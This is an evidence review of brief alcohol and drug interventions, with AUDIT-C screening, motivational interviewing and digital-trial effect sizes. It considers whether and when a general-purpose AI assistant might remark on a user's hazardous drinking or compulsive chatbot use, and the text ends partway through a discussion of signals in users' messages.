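# Designing brief interventions for AI assistants whose users show risky patterns

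## What brief interventions are, and where an assistant might use one

A brief intervention is a short, structured conversation about a risky behaviour with someone who did not ask for treatment. It usually takes place in a doctor's surgery or an emergency department and is usually about alcohol. For example, a patient comes in with a sprained wrist or high blood pressure and answers a few questions about drinking, and the doctor or nurse explains what the answers imply and what might help. *Effectiveness of brief alcohol interventions in primary care populations* (Kaner, Beyer and colleagues, 2018), a Cochrane review of 69 trials, sets the limit at five sessions and under 60 minutes in total. In ordinary practice, a doctor has 5 to 15 minutes and a nurse has 20 to 30. An ultra-brief intervention is a single message, a leaflet or both, and takes about a minute or less.

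AI assistants, the general-purpose chatbots that people use for emails, recipes and advice, encounter people in much the same position as that patient: they want help with something else and mention in passing a habit that may be harmful. A sentence or two from the assistant would be closer in length to an ultra-brief intervention than to the conversations in most of the trials, which limits how far the evidence applies to assistants.

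### Where the idea came from

The first trial took place at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, around the start of the 1960s. *The early history of ideas on brief interventions for alcohol* (McCambridge and Cunningham, 2014) describes how a psychiatrist and a social worker met alcoholic men in the emergency room, offered sympathy and practical help, and tried to get them to an outpatient clinic. Of these men, 65 made a first visit, compared with 5 of those who got the usual care. The conversation was meant only to lead the men into treatment. In 1977 two British clinicians, Edwards and Orford, went further and gave married men with drinking problems a single session of advice, with their wives taking part. These men did as well as others who got a hospital stay and long aftercare. At about the same time, a London team found that brief advice from a family doctor led more patients to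 quit smoking.

During the 1980s the World Health Organization (WHO) turned this into a public health programme and moved the target from alcoholics to heavier drinkers who had not yet come to much harm. Babor, Higgins-Biddle and colleagues (2001) explain in *The Alcohol Use Disorders Identification Test* that the target changed because, although dependent drinkers run the highest individual risk, most of the harm falls on the many other people who drink too much.

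Researchers later applied the format to drug use and other health problems. Enthusiasm has since cooled, and McCambridge (2021) wrote in *Reimagining brief interventions for alcohol* that the idea of improving a whole population's health through such programmes alone no longer has support. But the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (2025) still recommended, in a draft, that clinicians screen all adults and counsel those who drink at risky levels.

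### From hazardous use to dependence

Hazardous use is drinking or drug use that raises the risk of harm, whether or not harm has occurred. Harmful use has already damaged the person's physical or mental health. Dependence, the severe end of the range, means use with impaired control, and often tolerance (needing more for the same effect) and withdrawal. *Brief Intervention for Hazardous and Harmful Drinking* (Babor and Higgins-Biddle, 2001) says a diagnosis of dependence requires at least three of six signs within the past twelve months: a strong desire or compulsion to drink, trouble controlling it, withdrawal, tolerance, neglect of other pleasures and interests, and continued drinking despite clear evidence of harm. It also advises health workers to describe the drinking rather than label the drinker, because "hazardous drinking" provokes less defensiveness than "alcoholic".

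NICE, which writes health guidance for England, gives thresholds for the lower part of the range in its *Glossary*. It counts alcohol in units of about 8 g. Hazardous drinking starts above 14 units a week, and harmful drinking starts at 35 units a week for women and 50 for men.

Over three weeks, a user might ask an assistant for sleep tips, mention drinking half a bottle of wine every night, and then ask for an email excusing a missed morning at work. Half a bottle contains about 38 g of alcohol, which adds up to about 270 g a week, or roughly 33 units. That is hazardous for anyone, and for a woman it is two units short of harmful. It is also close to the average of 244 g a week that participants in the trials reviewed by Kaner and colleagues were drinking when they joined. Nothing the user has written suggests dependence, but three messages are limited evidence, and the user has not connected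 the missed morning with the wine.

### How screening picks people out

Screening means asking everyone the same short set of questions to find the people at risk among those who came about something else. The standard tool for alcohol is the Alcohol Use Disorders Identification Test (AUDIT), which the WHO group developed with nearly 2,000 patients in six countries. It has ten questions, each worth up to 4 points. AUDIT-C consists of the first three questions, which are about consumption. The table gives the points on the British form, *Alcohol use disorders identification test consumption (AUDIT C)*, and the example user's score.

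| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Example user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often do you drink? | Never | Monthly or less | 2 to 4 times a month | 2 to 3 times a week | 4 or more times a week | 4 |
| How many units on a typical drinking day? | 2 or fewer | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 | 7 to 9 | At least 10 | 1 or 2 |
| How often, over the past year, at least 6 units (women) or 8 units (men) in one session? | Never | Less than once a month | About once a month | About once a week | Every day or nearly so | 0, if never |

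The middle row is hard to score because half a bottle of 12% wine is 4.5 units, which falls between two bands. The 38 g figure, for a slightly stronger wine, is nearer 5 units. The last row is a guess, since the user has said nothing about heavier nights. The total is therefore 5 or 6. On the British form, 5 is a positive screen, 5 to 7 means increasing risk, 8 to 10 higher risk, and 11 or 12 possible dependence. If the user finishes the whole bottle once a week, the score rises to 8 or 9.

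The size of a standard drink varies between countries, which changes the score. The WHO version uses drinks of about 10 g, which makes the example user's total 5. An American drink is 14 g according to *USAUDIT* (2017), so half a bottle is fewer than three drinks and the total could be as low as 4. Thresholds also vary. The US Department of Veterans Affairs treats 4 as positive for men and 3 for women. *Effectiveness of screening and ultra-brief intervention for hazardous drinking in primary care* (2025), a Japanese trial, used 5 for men and 4 for women. The example user screens positive under all of these rules, in several cases with a score exactly at the threshold.

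Under the UK's *Clinical guidelines for alcohol treatment*, staff follow a positive AUDIT-C with the remaining seven questions of the full test. They offer a brief intervention to people who score 8 to 19. A score of 20 or more suggests dependence, and staff should offer those people a referral to a specialist instead. One of the seven questions is how often drinking has kept the person from doing what others expected of them. If the wine did cause the missed morning, and that happened once, the answer adds one point, for a total of 6 or 7. The facts in the chat therefore put the user just below the threshold for a brief intervention, but a nurse would need the other six answers to know whether the user reaches it.

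A screen's sensitivity is the share of people with the problem that it catches, and its specificity is the share of people without the problem that it correctly rules out. For heavy drinking or an alcohol disorder, *AUDIT C Overview* gives a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.72 for men at a threshold of 4, and 0.66 and 0.94 for women at a threshold of 3. These figures apply to people who answered the three questions, so they do not carry over to an assistant that infers the answers from passing remarks.

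Clinics also screen everyone because, as Babor and colleagues warn, health workers who question only the patients they suspect miss the majority of excessive drinkers. An assistant that reacts only to what users volunteer misses users at risk in the same way. An assistant can look for a risky pattern, meaning repeated signs across a user's messages of behaviour likely to harm that user.

### What the conversation contains

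The usual recipe goes by the acronym FRAMES. In the versions that NICE and Kaner and colleagues give, its six ingredients are:

- Feedback: information about this person's own risk, such as what an AUDIT score means.
- Responsibility: the decision to change belongs to the person.
- Advice: a clear recommendation. NICE adds "when requested", which is a real restriction for anyone who raises the subject uninvited.
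- Menu of options: several possible ways to change, such as drinking less each night or keeping some nights free of alcohol.
- Empathy: a warm, reflective and understanding manner.
- Self-efficacy: support for the person's belief that they can do it.

A designer who writes all six FRAMES elements into an assistant's instructions is following custom, with little evidence of which ones are effective. According to McCambridge and Cunningham, the reviewers who introduced the acronym to the journals in 1993 meant it as a guide to content worth studying, but the studies that should have followed were not done. Kaner and colleagues were still calling for them in 2018.

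Many of the newer interventions also borrow from motivational interviewing (MI), a counselling style that draws out the person's own reasons for change rather than supplying them. The psychologist William Miller named it in a 1983 essay, and Tavistock and Portman's *What is motivational interviewing?* traces it to his work with problem drinkers and the influence of the humanistic psychologist Carl Rogers. Miller and Rollnick (2023), in *Motivational Interviewing*, treat its component skills, such as empathic listening, as learnable. The counsellor listens for change talk, what the person says in favour of changing ("I'd probably sleep better"), and sustain talk, what they say in favour of staying the same ("it's how I wind down"). MI is partly meant to avoid reactance, the urge to resist when a message seems to threaten one's freedom to choose.

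Researchers often also measure readiness to change, which is people's own rating of how willing they are to change. In a study by So and colleagues, patients were asked whether they were considering improving their drinking habits, with answers ranging from already working on it to no improvement needed. This rating doesn't measure behaviour, because someone can intend to improve for years and still drink the same amount.

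### How trials express an effect

The simplest measure of an intervention's effect is the mean difference, which is the difference between the average results of the group that got the intervention and the group that did not, in natural units such as grams of alcohol. The standardised mean difference (SMD) divides this difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. Researchers use it to compare trials that measured different things, such as drinks in one and money lost in another. Hedges' g is one version of the SMD, and a value of about 0.2 usually counts as small.

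The Japanese trial reported both. The intervention group ended up drinking 27.8 g more alcohol per four weeks than the other group, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Hedges' g was 0.02, which implies a standard deviation of about 1,400 g. An SMD of 0.2 among these patients would therefore mean a gap of about 280 g per four weeks, or 70 g a week. That is nearly two of the example user's seven evenings of wine, so a "small" effect can be a fair amount of alcohol.

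### The patterns an assistant may meet

Alcohol has by far the most direct trial evidence. Researchers have also run trials on smoking and other drugs, and far fewer on gambling. The alcohol findings could still plausibly apply to gambling, because gambling also involves a quantity to give feedback on, and cutting down makes sense as a goal.

The argument for using brief interventions for disordered eating rests mostly on an analogy with alcohol. One weakness of the analogy is that feedback on numbers is central to a conversation about alcohol, while numbers about food or weight could feed the preoccupation that causes the problem.

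Compulsive or dependent use of the assistant itself is newer, and researchers still disagree about what it is. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries by people who felt their use was addictive. They found three types: escapist roleplay, attachment to the chatbot as a companion, and an endless pursuit of questions and answers that they call the epistemic rabbit hole. Users reported conflict with the rest of their lives and relapse after trying to stop, both familiar from other addictions. Critics reply that there is too little evidence of real impairment to call this addiction. The study cannot settle that or show how common the problem is, because it used posts from people who already thought they had one. It also did not test any intervention. A warning from the assistant would be odd in this case,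 because it would come from the thing the person cannot stop using.

The last pattern is growing delusional conviction, in which a false belief, such as having made a world-changing discovery or being under surveillance, becomes stronger over weeks of conversation. The analogy is weakest here, because a brief intervention relies on the person to weigh the drawbacks and benefits of a habit, and someone who is losing touch with reality may not be able to do that.

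Even for alcohol, applying the evidence from clinics to chat requires an inference. Kaner and colleagues excluded websites, apps and computer programs, which another Cochrane review covers. But people who open a drinking app have chosen the subject, unlike someone who asked an assistant to write an email.

### How a chat differs from a clinic

People chatting with an assistant have not consented to screening, and they may not know if it is adding up their remarks about wine. In a clinic, staff should explain why they are asking about alcohol and promise confidentiality, and the Japanese patients signed a consent form.

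Like the patients in the trials, the user came for something else. But a patient in a surgery is there about health, and Babor and Higgins-Biddle report that patients generally see questions about drinking as part of a health worker's job. People who want help with an email don't expect such questions from an assistant.

The assistant also can only see text. A nurse can smell alcohol on a patient's breath, postpone the questions if the patient is drunk, or send a blood sample for testing. A user's message about drinking half a bottle a night might be accurate, an underestimate or a joke, or it might be about somebody else.

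What an assistant remembers between conversations depends on the product and the user's settings. An assistant that keeps nothing can't connect a question about sleep, a remark about wine and a request for an email made in separate conversations, so it can't notice a risky pattern across them. This affects the choice between a triggered comment and a timed reminder. A triggered comment responds to something the user has said, so it depends on what the system retains and how well it interprets that information. A timed reminder appears on a fixed schedule, whatever the user has said. It requires no inference about the person, but it reaches people who don't drink as well as the example user.

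An assistant does not have a clinician's duty of care, and usually nobody follows up with the user. In an influential Swedish trial, by contrast, heavy drinkers saw a nurse every month and a doctor every three months. The WHO's sample script for a five-minute talk ends by inviting the patient to come back if cutting down proves too hard. British staff who refer someone to a service do best to make sure the service is expecting them. The user in the example may close the window after the email and never mention wine again, and the assistant's developer will not learn whether the drinking changed.

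Finally, a single policy in a widely used assistant reaches millions of people. A nurse who phrases something clumsily upsets one patient and can do better with the next, but the assistant's rule applies in every conversation that fits it. Even if the rule matched AUDIT-C's specificity of 0.94 for women, it would wrongly flag 60,000 of every million women who have no drinking problem.

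## How much change to expect

A rule that sets off false alarms across millions of conversations is worth having only if it does enough good in the conversations it flags correctly. The trials suggest a small benefit for alcohol use and almost none for other drug use. For several other patterns an assistant may encounter, there is no estimate.

### Alcohol

The standard figure for face-to-face conversations comes from Kaner and colleagues' review of 69 trials, which enrolled 33,642 people, nearly all in general practices and emergency departments. The main analysis used 34 of those trials, with 15,197 people. After one year, people who had the conversation drank 20 g less alcohol a week than people who got minimal advice or none. That is about 8% of the starting average of 244 g a week. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data, is 12 to 28 g.

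The example user would go from drinking about 270 g of alcohol a week to about 250 g, a difference of a quarter of a bottle of wine. That is still about 31 units a week, more than twice the amount at which hazardous drinking starts, and the user would probably give the same AUDIT-C answers as before.

Other measures changed even less. The conversation prevented 0.08 binges a week (about four a year) and 0.13 drinking days a week (about seven a year). The amount people drank on a drinking day hardly changed (0.2 g less, with an interval from 3.1 g less to 2.7 g more). These changes don't add up to 20 g a week, since seven fewer evenings of wine a year would cut the example user's drinking by only about 5 g a week. The mismatch may arise because only 10 to 15 trials reported each of these outcomes, but it is a reason not to treat the 20 g as exact.

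The trials' results also varied more than chance would explain. I², the share of variation between trial results that reflects real differences rather than chance, was 73%. So 20 g is an average over conversations whose benefits differed considerably.

*Effects of brief substance use interventions delivered in general medical settings* (Tanner-Smith, Parr and colleagues, 2022) covers an overlapping but larger set of 116 trials on alcohol and drugs. It pools the 111 trials with usable results, which had 62,263 participants. Conversations about alcohol had an effect on drinking of 0.12 (Hedges' g), but no clear effect on the consequences of drinking (0.05, with an interval that includes zero). The effect on drinking seemed to depend on the setting. It was 0.17 in general medical settings, which the paper translates as one fewer drinking day a month, and an inconclusive 0.05 in emergency departments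 and trauma centres.

### What the average hides

An average fall of 20 g of alcohol could mean that everyone drinks one glass less, or that one person in ten cuts down by 200 g and the other nine don't change. A designer would want to know which, because in the second case most users who receive the intervention don't benefit from it.

Some evidence supports the second picture. *Which interventions for alcohol use should be included in a universal healthcare benefit package?*, a review of reviews, cites an estimate that brief interventions in primary care lower the share of people who drink heavily by 10.5 percentage points. So about one person in ten stops counting as a heavy drinker because of the conversation. The other nine either keep drinking heavily or would have cut down anyway. This doesn't settle the matter, because some of those who changed category may have started just above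 the line and cut only a glass or two.

Either version is worth having across a large population. If a million people like those in the trials each drank 20 g less alcohol a week, their total consumption would fall by 2.5 million UK units a week. This is the usual public health case for brief interventions, and a developer whose product has a huge number of users can reasonably make it too. But a benefit across a population doesn't justify telling the example user that a comment like this one usually helps.

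The average also misleads anyone who judges a single case by what happens next. In *App-based skills training to reduce problem drinking among adult internet help-seekers*, Chen, Berman and colleagues (2026) recruited 576 Swedish adults who had searched online for help with drinking. Half got an app that trains skills for drinking less, and half got an app that only gives information. Participants started at 28 standard drinks a week. Six weeks later both groups reported drinking about 10 fewer, and the drop lasted to 26 weeks, with no significant difference between the groups. A Swedish standard drink is 12 g, so each group reported drinking around 125 g a week less. That is six times the effect that Kaner and colleagues measured, but none of it can be attributed to the skills training, because the group without the training reported a similar drop.

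Several things could produce a drop like that. People look for help when their drinking is at its worst, and a bad month tends to be followed by a more ordinary one (regression to the mean). Deciding to look for help may itself have started the change, and the plain information may have helped. So if the example user mentions next month that they are drinking less, that is very weak evidence that the assistant's remark contributed.

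### Motivational interviewing

Many newer interventions borrow from motivational interviewing (MI), so a designer might hope that it improves on these modest figures. The main evidence is in Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?* (2023), which covers 93 trials and 22,776 people. Trained counsellors delivered all the MI in person, in one to nine sessions of 10 to 148 minutes, so much of it was longer than a brief intervention. The table gives the standardised mean differences in substance use. Positive numbers favour MI, and an asterisk marks results whose confidence interval includes zero.

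| MI compared with | Straight after | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12* |
| Usual treatment | −0.14 | 0.07* | 0.12 | 0.06* |
| Assessment and feedback | no data | 0.09* | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Another active treatment | 0.07* | 0.05* | 0.08* | 0.03* |

The 0.48 is the figure most likely to be quoted in a product proposal, but it is one of the least reliable. It comes from six trials with 471 people and has an interval of 0.07 to 0.89. By the medium term, the advantage over doing nothing had shrunk to 0.12. The reviewers rated 69 of the 93 trials at high risk of bias in at least one respect, and rated their certainty as low or very low for every result in the first two rows.

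Which row applies depends on what the assistant would otherwise do. If it would say nothing about the wine, the first row applies. If it would give ordinary factual advice, the comparison is nearer to the lower rows, where MI mostly makes little difference. The exception is the third row, where MI did better than assessment and feedback by 0.24 at the later follow-ups. Cochrane's reviewers had moderate certainty in that result, although the long-term figure is based on three trials. MI also made no detectable difference to readiness to change (0.05 against no intervention), even though its purpose is to strengthen motivation.

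More recent trials have had broadly similar results. Ho, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of brief motivational interviewing for alcohol misuse*, reviewed 32 trials from 2015 to 2025 and found that drinking generally fell, but that the effects often faded after 6 to 12 months and were less reliable in people who also had psychiatric problems. They did not calculate a pooled effect because the trials were too different, and they rated only three at low risk of bias. They also excluded fully automated programs, reasoning that software may not reproduce the relationship that MI depends on. The evidence in both reviews therefore doesn't cover an assistant that uses MI phrases.

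### Drugs other than alcohol

Many people expected the same kind of conversation to work for other drugs. *Screening and Brief Intervention for Unhealthy Drug Use* (Saitz, 2014) reports that the US government spent about half a billion dollars in a decade on clinical programmes that screened and counselled people for alcohol and drug use together. Two large American trials then properly tested the screening and counselling for drug use.

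*Screening and brief intervention for drug use in primary care* (Saitz, Palfai and colleagues, 2013) reports the first trial, known as ASPIRE. The researchers screened primary care patients and randomised 528 who used drugs to a short structured interview, a longer session adapted from MI, or no conversation. The drug of most concern was marijuana for 63% of them and cocaine or opioids for most of the rest. Six months later the researchers reached 98% of the participants, an unusually high rate for this kind of trial. People who had no conversation had used their main drug on 11.5 of the past 30 days, compared with 11.2 after the short interview and 12.1 after the longer session. Analysing each drug separately, or separating people with more severe use from those with less, did not change the result.

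Roy-Byrne and colleagues ran the second trial, *Brief intervention for problem drug use in safety-net primary care settings* (2014), in seven Washington State clinics for low-income patients. They gave 435 patients one MI session, a handout with a list of services, and a follow-up phone call if they could reach them. Another 433 got only the handout and the list. After three months, drug use had fallen from 14.4 days a month to 11.9 in the MI group and from 13.3 to 9.8 in the handout group. The handout group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance, and no difference emerged over the rest of the year.

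An earlier World Health Organization trial had a positive result. It enrolled 731 adults in Australia, Brazil, India and the United States whose drug use put them at moderate risk on the ASSIST, a WHO questionnaire about substance use. *2013 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist* (Gordon, Bertholet and colleagues, 2013) reports that three months after a single session, risk scores had fallen by 18%, compared with 11% in the control group. Saitz gives the same result in points, which makes it look less impressive. On a scale that goes up to 338, both groups started at 36, and the session group ended at 30 and the control group at 32. Results also differed by country. In Australia, scores fell by 8 points with the session and not at all without it, while at the American sites they fell by 5 points with the session and 9 without. The trial's researchers suspected that the long American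 consent procedure had acted as an intervention on everybody. The trial did no drug tests, and nobody knows what a two-point difference means for a person's health.

Two other trials in Saitz's review are more encouraging. In one, which used hair tests, a single conversation raised abstinence from opioids by 9 percentage points and from cocaine by 5. In the other, patients who got brief advice, a video doctor and two follow-up calls reported four fewer days of drug use, but no drug tests confirmed this.

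The average effect of interventions aimed at drugs is close to zero when trials are pooled. Tanner-Smith and colleagues found a Hedges' g of 0.08 on mixed drug use and 0.06 on cannabis use, though the cannabis effect was no longer significant once they allowed for the number of comparisons. Berny, Nichols and colleagues (2025) examined the cannabis results from the same collection of trials more closely in *Brief Drug Interventions Delivered in General Medical Settings*. Across 17 studies, the effect on the amount or frequency of use was 0.01 in the first five months and 0.04 from six months to a year, and none of the 23 individual results behind those averages was significant. These results varied little between trials, unlike the alcohol results, so there is little sign that success in some trials was offset by failure in others.

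The possible exception is the emergency department, where the later effect on cannabis use was 0.13, just short of significance. The effect was between 0.15 and 0.19 when Berny and colleagues included different measurements. They suggest that a patient whose drug use has just led to an emergency may be more ready to change. The alcohol results don't fit this explanation, because the emergency department was the weaker setting for alcohol.

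A short conversation works a little for alcohol but not for drugs. Saitz argues that this is because many heavy drinkers think their drinking is normal, and some cut down when they learn what it is doing to them. People who use illegal drugs do so despite the law and general disapproval, and mostly know at least some of the risks. "Drug use" also covers everything from an occasional joint to injecting heroin, and one short talk is unlikely to suit all of it. No trial has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, an assistant's comment is most likely to help when it tells people something they don't know. The example user may well not know that half a bottle a night is more than twice the guideline, but someone who mentions using cocaine every weekend probably doesn't need to hear that cocaine is risky.

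### Who benefits

If the benefit is concentrated in some people, an assistant could in principle offer the intervention only to them. Schweer-Collins, Parr and colleagues (*Investigating for Whom Brief Substance Use Interventions Are Most Effective*, 2023) requested raw data from the 116 trials to find such groups, and obtained it for 29 trials with 12,074 people.

At three months, women drank less often (g of 0.10) and had fewer binges (0.09) and alcohol-related problems (0.16). They were also more likely to enter treatment. The same analyses showed no benefit for men. People who had not finished high school drank less often (0.16). No group significantly reduced how much it drank, and none reduced its use of cannabis or other drugs.

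These results are too fragile to build into a product. Kaner and colleagues found that both men and women drank less after a brief intervention, but an overview of 24 earlier reviews found little evidence of benefit for women. Schweer-Collins and colleagues think individual records give a more accurate answer than comparing trials by their share of women. They may be right, but three quarters of the trials are missing from their data. They also tested many combinations of group, outcome and follow-up time, although they corrected for this. A designer would most like to know whether the effect depends on how heavily someone already drinks, but nearly 80% of the participants had no usable data on that.

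### Digital interventions

An assistant is software, so trials of websites, apps and text messages are in one way a closer match than trials of talks with a nurse. Their results for alcohol are about as good. Cochrane's *Does personalised advice via computer or mobile devices reduce heavy drinking?* (2017) pooled data on weekly drinking from 41 trials with 19,241 people. Those who got personalised advice drank 23 g less alcohol a week than those who got nothing or general information (confidence interval 15 to 30 g). The reviewers cautioned that the true figure may be lower, partly because trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

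An update, *Digital interventions for reducing alcohol use in general populations* (2023), added 35 newer studies and found a reduction of 4.1 g of alcohol a day, or about 29 g a week. People who used the programs also had about one fewer heavy drinking session a month. Both reviews searched for trials before general-purpose chatbots became widely available.

People seem to benefit more from a practitioner than from software at first, but the advantage fades. In the 2017 review, five small trials compared the two directly and found a difference of half a gram of alcohol a week. Those trials had only 390 participants in total, and the confidence interval extends about 25 g in each direction, which is wider than the whole effect of the intervention. *Practitioner and digitally delivered interventions for reducing hazardous and harmful alcohol consumption* (2023) used a network meta-analysis,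 which also compares two treatments indirectly, through trials that tested each against something else. Across 201 trials with 94,753 people, practitioners did better than software by 23 g a week at one month and 14 g at six months. By twelve months the difference was 6 g, with no good evidence that it was real.

The newer individual trials have mixed results. In *Effectiveness of a digital intervention versus alcohol information for online help-seekers*, Swedish participants who got the intervention were drinking 30 g less alcohol a week than the comparison group at four months. *Do engagement and behavioural mechanisms underpin the effectiveness of the Drink Less app?* describes a British trial in which recommending the app reduced drinking by two units (16 g) a week compared with the usual online advice. Chen and colleagues, as described above, found no difference.

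The participants in all three trials had some interest in drinking less, or had at least signed up for something about alcohol. A German trial by Staudt, John and colleagues (2025), reported in *Four-Year Effects of a Computer-Based Brief Alcohol Intervention Targeting Alcohol Users*, is a better match for an assistant that raises the subject uninvited. Study staff approached people waiting at a municipal registry office on other business, and randomised 1,646 adults who had drunk any alcohol in the past year. Half received up to three letters over six months. A computer program wrote the letters from each person's answers, comparing their drinking with other people's and following the principles of MI.

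The letters had no clear benefit after one year and none after three. After four years, the group that got no letters had cut down and the group that got them had not, leaving a 29% difference in weekly drinks. Three letters seem unlikely to have caused that so much later, and the difference may be due to chance. Most trials enrol only people who drink above a certain level, but this one took almost any drinker, and light drinkers have little to cut. Still, this was a large trial of computer-written feedback for people who hadn't asked for it, and the feedback did not work over the long term.

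Digital programs appear to reduce drug use more than conversations in clinics do. *Digital interventions targeting excessive substance use and substance use disorders* cites pooled effects of 0.33 on cannabis use for prevention programs, 0.12 on cannabis use for treatment programs, and 0.36 on opioid use. The programs are mostly courses that people enrol in and work through. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is more like what the clinic trials tested, and drug use barely changed in those trials.

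### Whether people report their drinking truthfully

Nearly all these figures rely on what people say they drink. Saitz (2014), in *The best evidence for alcohol screening and brief intervention in primary care*, thinks this could account for the entire effect. Some patients will understate their drinking to please the researchers, and those who had a friendly conversation about cutting down have more reason to do so than those who didn't. Slight underreporting would be enough to produce a difference of 20 g a week. Most trials have no blood test or other biological check, and those that do have generally found no effect on it.

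One reply is to cite outcomes that are harder to fake. EBSCO's *Brief Motivational Interviewing Interventions in Primary Care Do Not Reduce Drug Use in Adults* describes an earlier trial with 774 patients in which hospital admissions fell along with drinking. The intervention was two visits to a doctor and two phone calls from a nurse, much more contact than a single remark. Gordon and colleagues mention a meta-analysis of emergency department trials in which alcohol-related injuries fell by half but drinking did not change significantly, so it is odd support for the claim that people really drink less.

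The digital trials are better evidence against this objection, because people who type their answers into a web form have no interviewer to please, and the effect is about the same size. They may still want to look good to the researchers or to themselves, so the trials only weaken the objection.

If patients in the alcohol trials reported drinking less only out of politeness, patients in the two drug trials, ASPIRE and the Washington trial, should have been at least as likely to report using less, since drug use is more embarrassing than drinking, but they reported no benefit. Saitz could answer that both drug trials also used biological tests, and that people are more candid when they expect a check. Some of the reduction in drinking is probably real, and 20 g probably overstates it, but nobody can say by how much.

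Saitz also doubts that the trials represent ordinary practice. Researchers often did the screening, trained the staff and checked that the conversation took place, none of which happens in a normal clinic. Nick Heather, another alcohol researcher, replied that most of the trials score as realistic on a standard scale. Saitz answered that any brief intervention in a doctor's surgery would score well on that scale, and that what matters is "does it work on a wet Wednesday in Wigan". As he reads them, two trials that left more to the clinics, the British SIPS trial and a Dutch one, found no effect. Gordon and colleagues report that the Dutch trial offered training and support to general practices, many of which barely took part. In the practices offered this help, they report, 36% of hazardous and harmful drinkers cut down to low-risk levels, compared with 47% where patients only got letters.

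An assistant avoids part of this problem because missed training and lack of time don't affect software. But the trials benefited from carefully selecting patients, and an assistant doesn't have that advantage.

### Which figures a designer can borrow

About 20 g of alcohol a week is a sensible upper limit for the reduction to expect from a comment to someone who drinks at hazardous levels. The digital trials found slightly larger reductions, but their participants had agreed to take part, entered their drinking and got feedback on it. An assistant that says two sentences about wine while drafting an email does much less. The closest match in length is the Japanese trial of an ultra-brief intervention, which found no reduction. The realistic range for a single remark is therefore from nothing to 20 g a week, and a plan that is worthwhile only at the top of that range is a poor one. If the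 user accepts an offer to talk about drinking, and the assistant asks questions and gives personal feedback, the digital trials are a much better guide.

To convert a standardised effect into grams of alcohol, a designer needs the standard deviation from a similar group. Weekly drinking had a standard deviation of about 216 g among Chen and colleagues' participants at the start, while the result of the other Swedish trial implies about 120 g. With these figures, Tanner-Smith and colleagues' standardised effect of 0.12 would mean a change of 14 to 26 g a week, which agrees well with the 20 g from Kaner and colleagues.

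For cannabis and other drugs, designers should assume that an unrequested comment from the assistant will have no effect on use. The assistant still shouldn't ignore drug use, since someone may need safety information or the name of a service.

None of these reviews measured gambling or disordered eating. The alcohol effect size cannot be converted into an expected reduction in gambling losses, because a few people with enormous losses make the standard deviation very large. A reduction of 0.12 standard deviations could therefore be a large sum that means little for a typical gambler. For disordered eating, it is uncertain even whether a brief intervention would help or harm. There are no trials of brief interventions for compulsive use of an assistant or growing delusional conviction, and so no effect sizes to use. A designer who wants the assistant to comment on either has to justify it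 on other grounds.

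## Deciding whether and when to say something

A remark that lowers drinking by 20 g of alcohol a week at best is worth making only to people who probably need it, and only when they can take it in. A designer therefore must decide what the assistant should treat as a warning sign, how sure it must be before it responds, and when in the conversation it should respond.

### Heavy use and problem use

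Amount of use is the easiest thing for an assistant's developer to measure, but on its own it is a poor sign of a problem. A programmer may use an assistant all day for work. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, define problematic use as use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life, and point out that heavy use can be purposeful and controlled. Alcohol is different because the amount is itself the risk. The example user's 33 units a week are hazardous however well the user is coping, whereas nobody has established a harmful number of messages.

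In August 2024, Suh and colleagues asked 114 American adults how strongly four motives led them to use AI: escape, company, entertainment and getting things done. A year later, the same people reported how often they used AI, what they used it for, and whether they had trouble controlling their use (problematic use). People with stronger motives of any kind reported more problematic use. Problematic use was more strongly correlated with emotional use, meaning turning to AI to manage feelings or get through difficulties, than with frequency of use (0.69 versus 0.44). In a statistical model, emotional use accounted for 60% of the link between overall motivation and later problematic use, and frequency accounted for 18%.

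These figures probably overstate the value of emotional use as a warning sign. The questionnaire on problematic use asks about turning to the chatbot for relief from helplessness or anxiety, so the study may partly be measuring the same thing twice. Participants answered both sets of questions in one survey, so it is unclear whether the emotional use came before or after the trouble. Only seven of the 114 scored above the midpoint of the scale, so the results mostly describe differences between people who had no serious problem.

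In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 whether they felt dependent on AI chatbots, and 74 agreed that they did. The typical dependent participant used a chatbot several times a day and said their use had increased a lot, while the typical participant in the other group used one several times a week and said their use had increased a little. The groups did not differ much in the length of a single session or in how long ago they had started using chatbots. This casts some doubt on laws in some American states that make companion chatbots show a warning after three hours. But Milton and colleagues counted only fairly large differences (a standardised difference above 0.7), so session length may still differ somewhat between the groups.

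"Dependent" is the participants' own word, and they seem to mean something milder by it than clinicians do. On average, the 74 participants disagreed with statements from existing questionnaires on AI dependence, such as "I rely too much on AI chatbots". They mostly described work and study. For example, a programmer's skills were fading from reviewing code instead of writing it, and a student handed in the chatbot's answers without reading the questions. Only five used chatbots for anything like companionship. Frequent use may therefore reflect a habit of handing over tasks, while the emotional use that Suh and colleagues measured is closer to the compulsive use an assistant might want to mention.

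A sharp rise in how often someone uses the assistant is a better sign of compulsive use than a long session, especially if the conversations have also become more emotional. It is still a weak sign, because use also rises before an exam or after a bereavement, and neither is a reason to comment on their use of the assistant.

Suh and colleagues also looked at nine personal characteristics, including loneliness, impulsivity and having a mental health condition. Only age was related to problematic use, with older participants reporting more of it. The sample was too small to rule out modest effects, but the results don't support monitoring lonely users more closely than others.

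### Signals in what people write

Users' statements about themselves are usually better evidence than how much they write. The most informative statements are an amount ("half a bottle every night"), a failed attempt to stop, and a problem that the user connects with the habit. Circumstances with many possible causes are the least informative.

Nearly all the evidence for the apparent pattern in the example user's three messages comes from the one that mentions wine. The drinking is hazardous on its own, whereas sleeping badly and missing a morning at work are common and would mean little without it. A second mention of the wine would therefore add more evidence than the other two messages combined.

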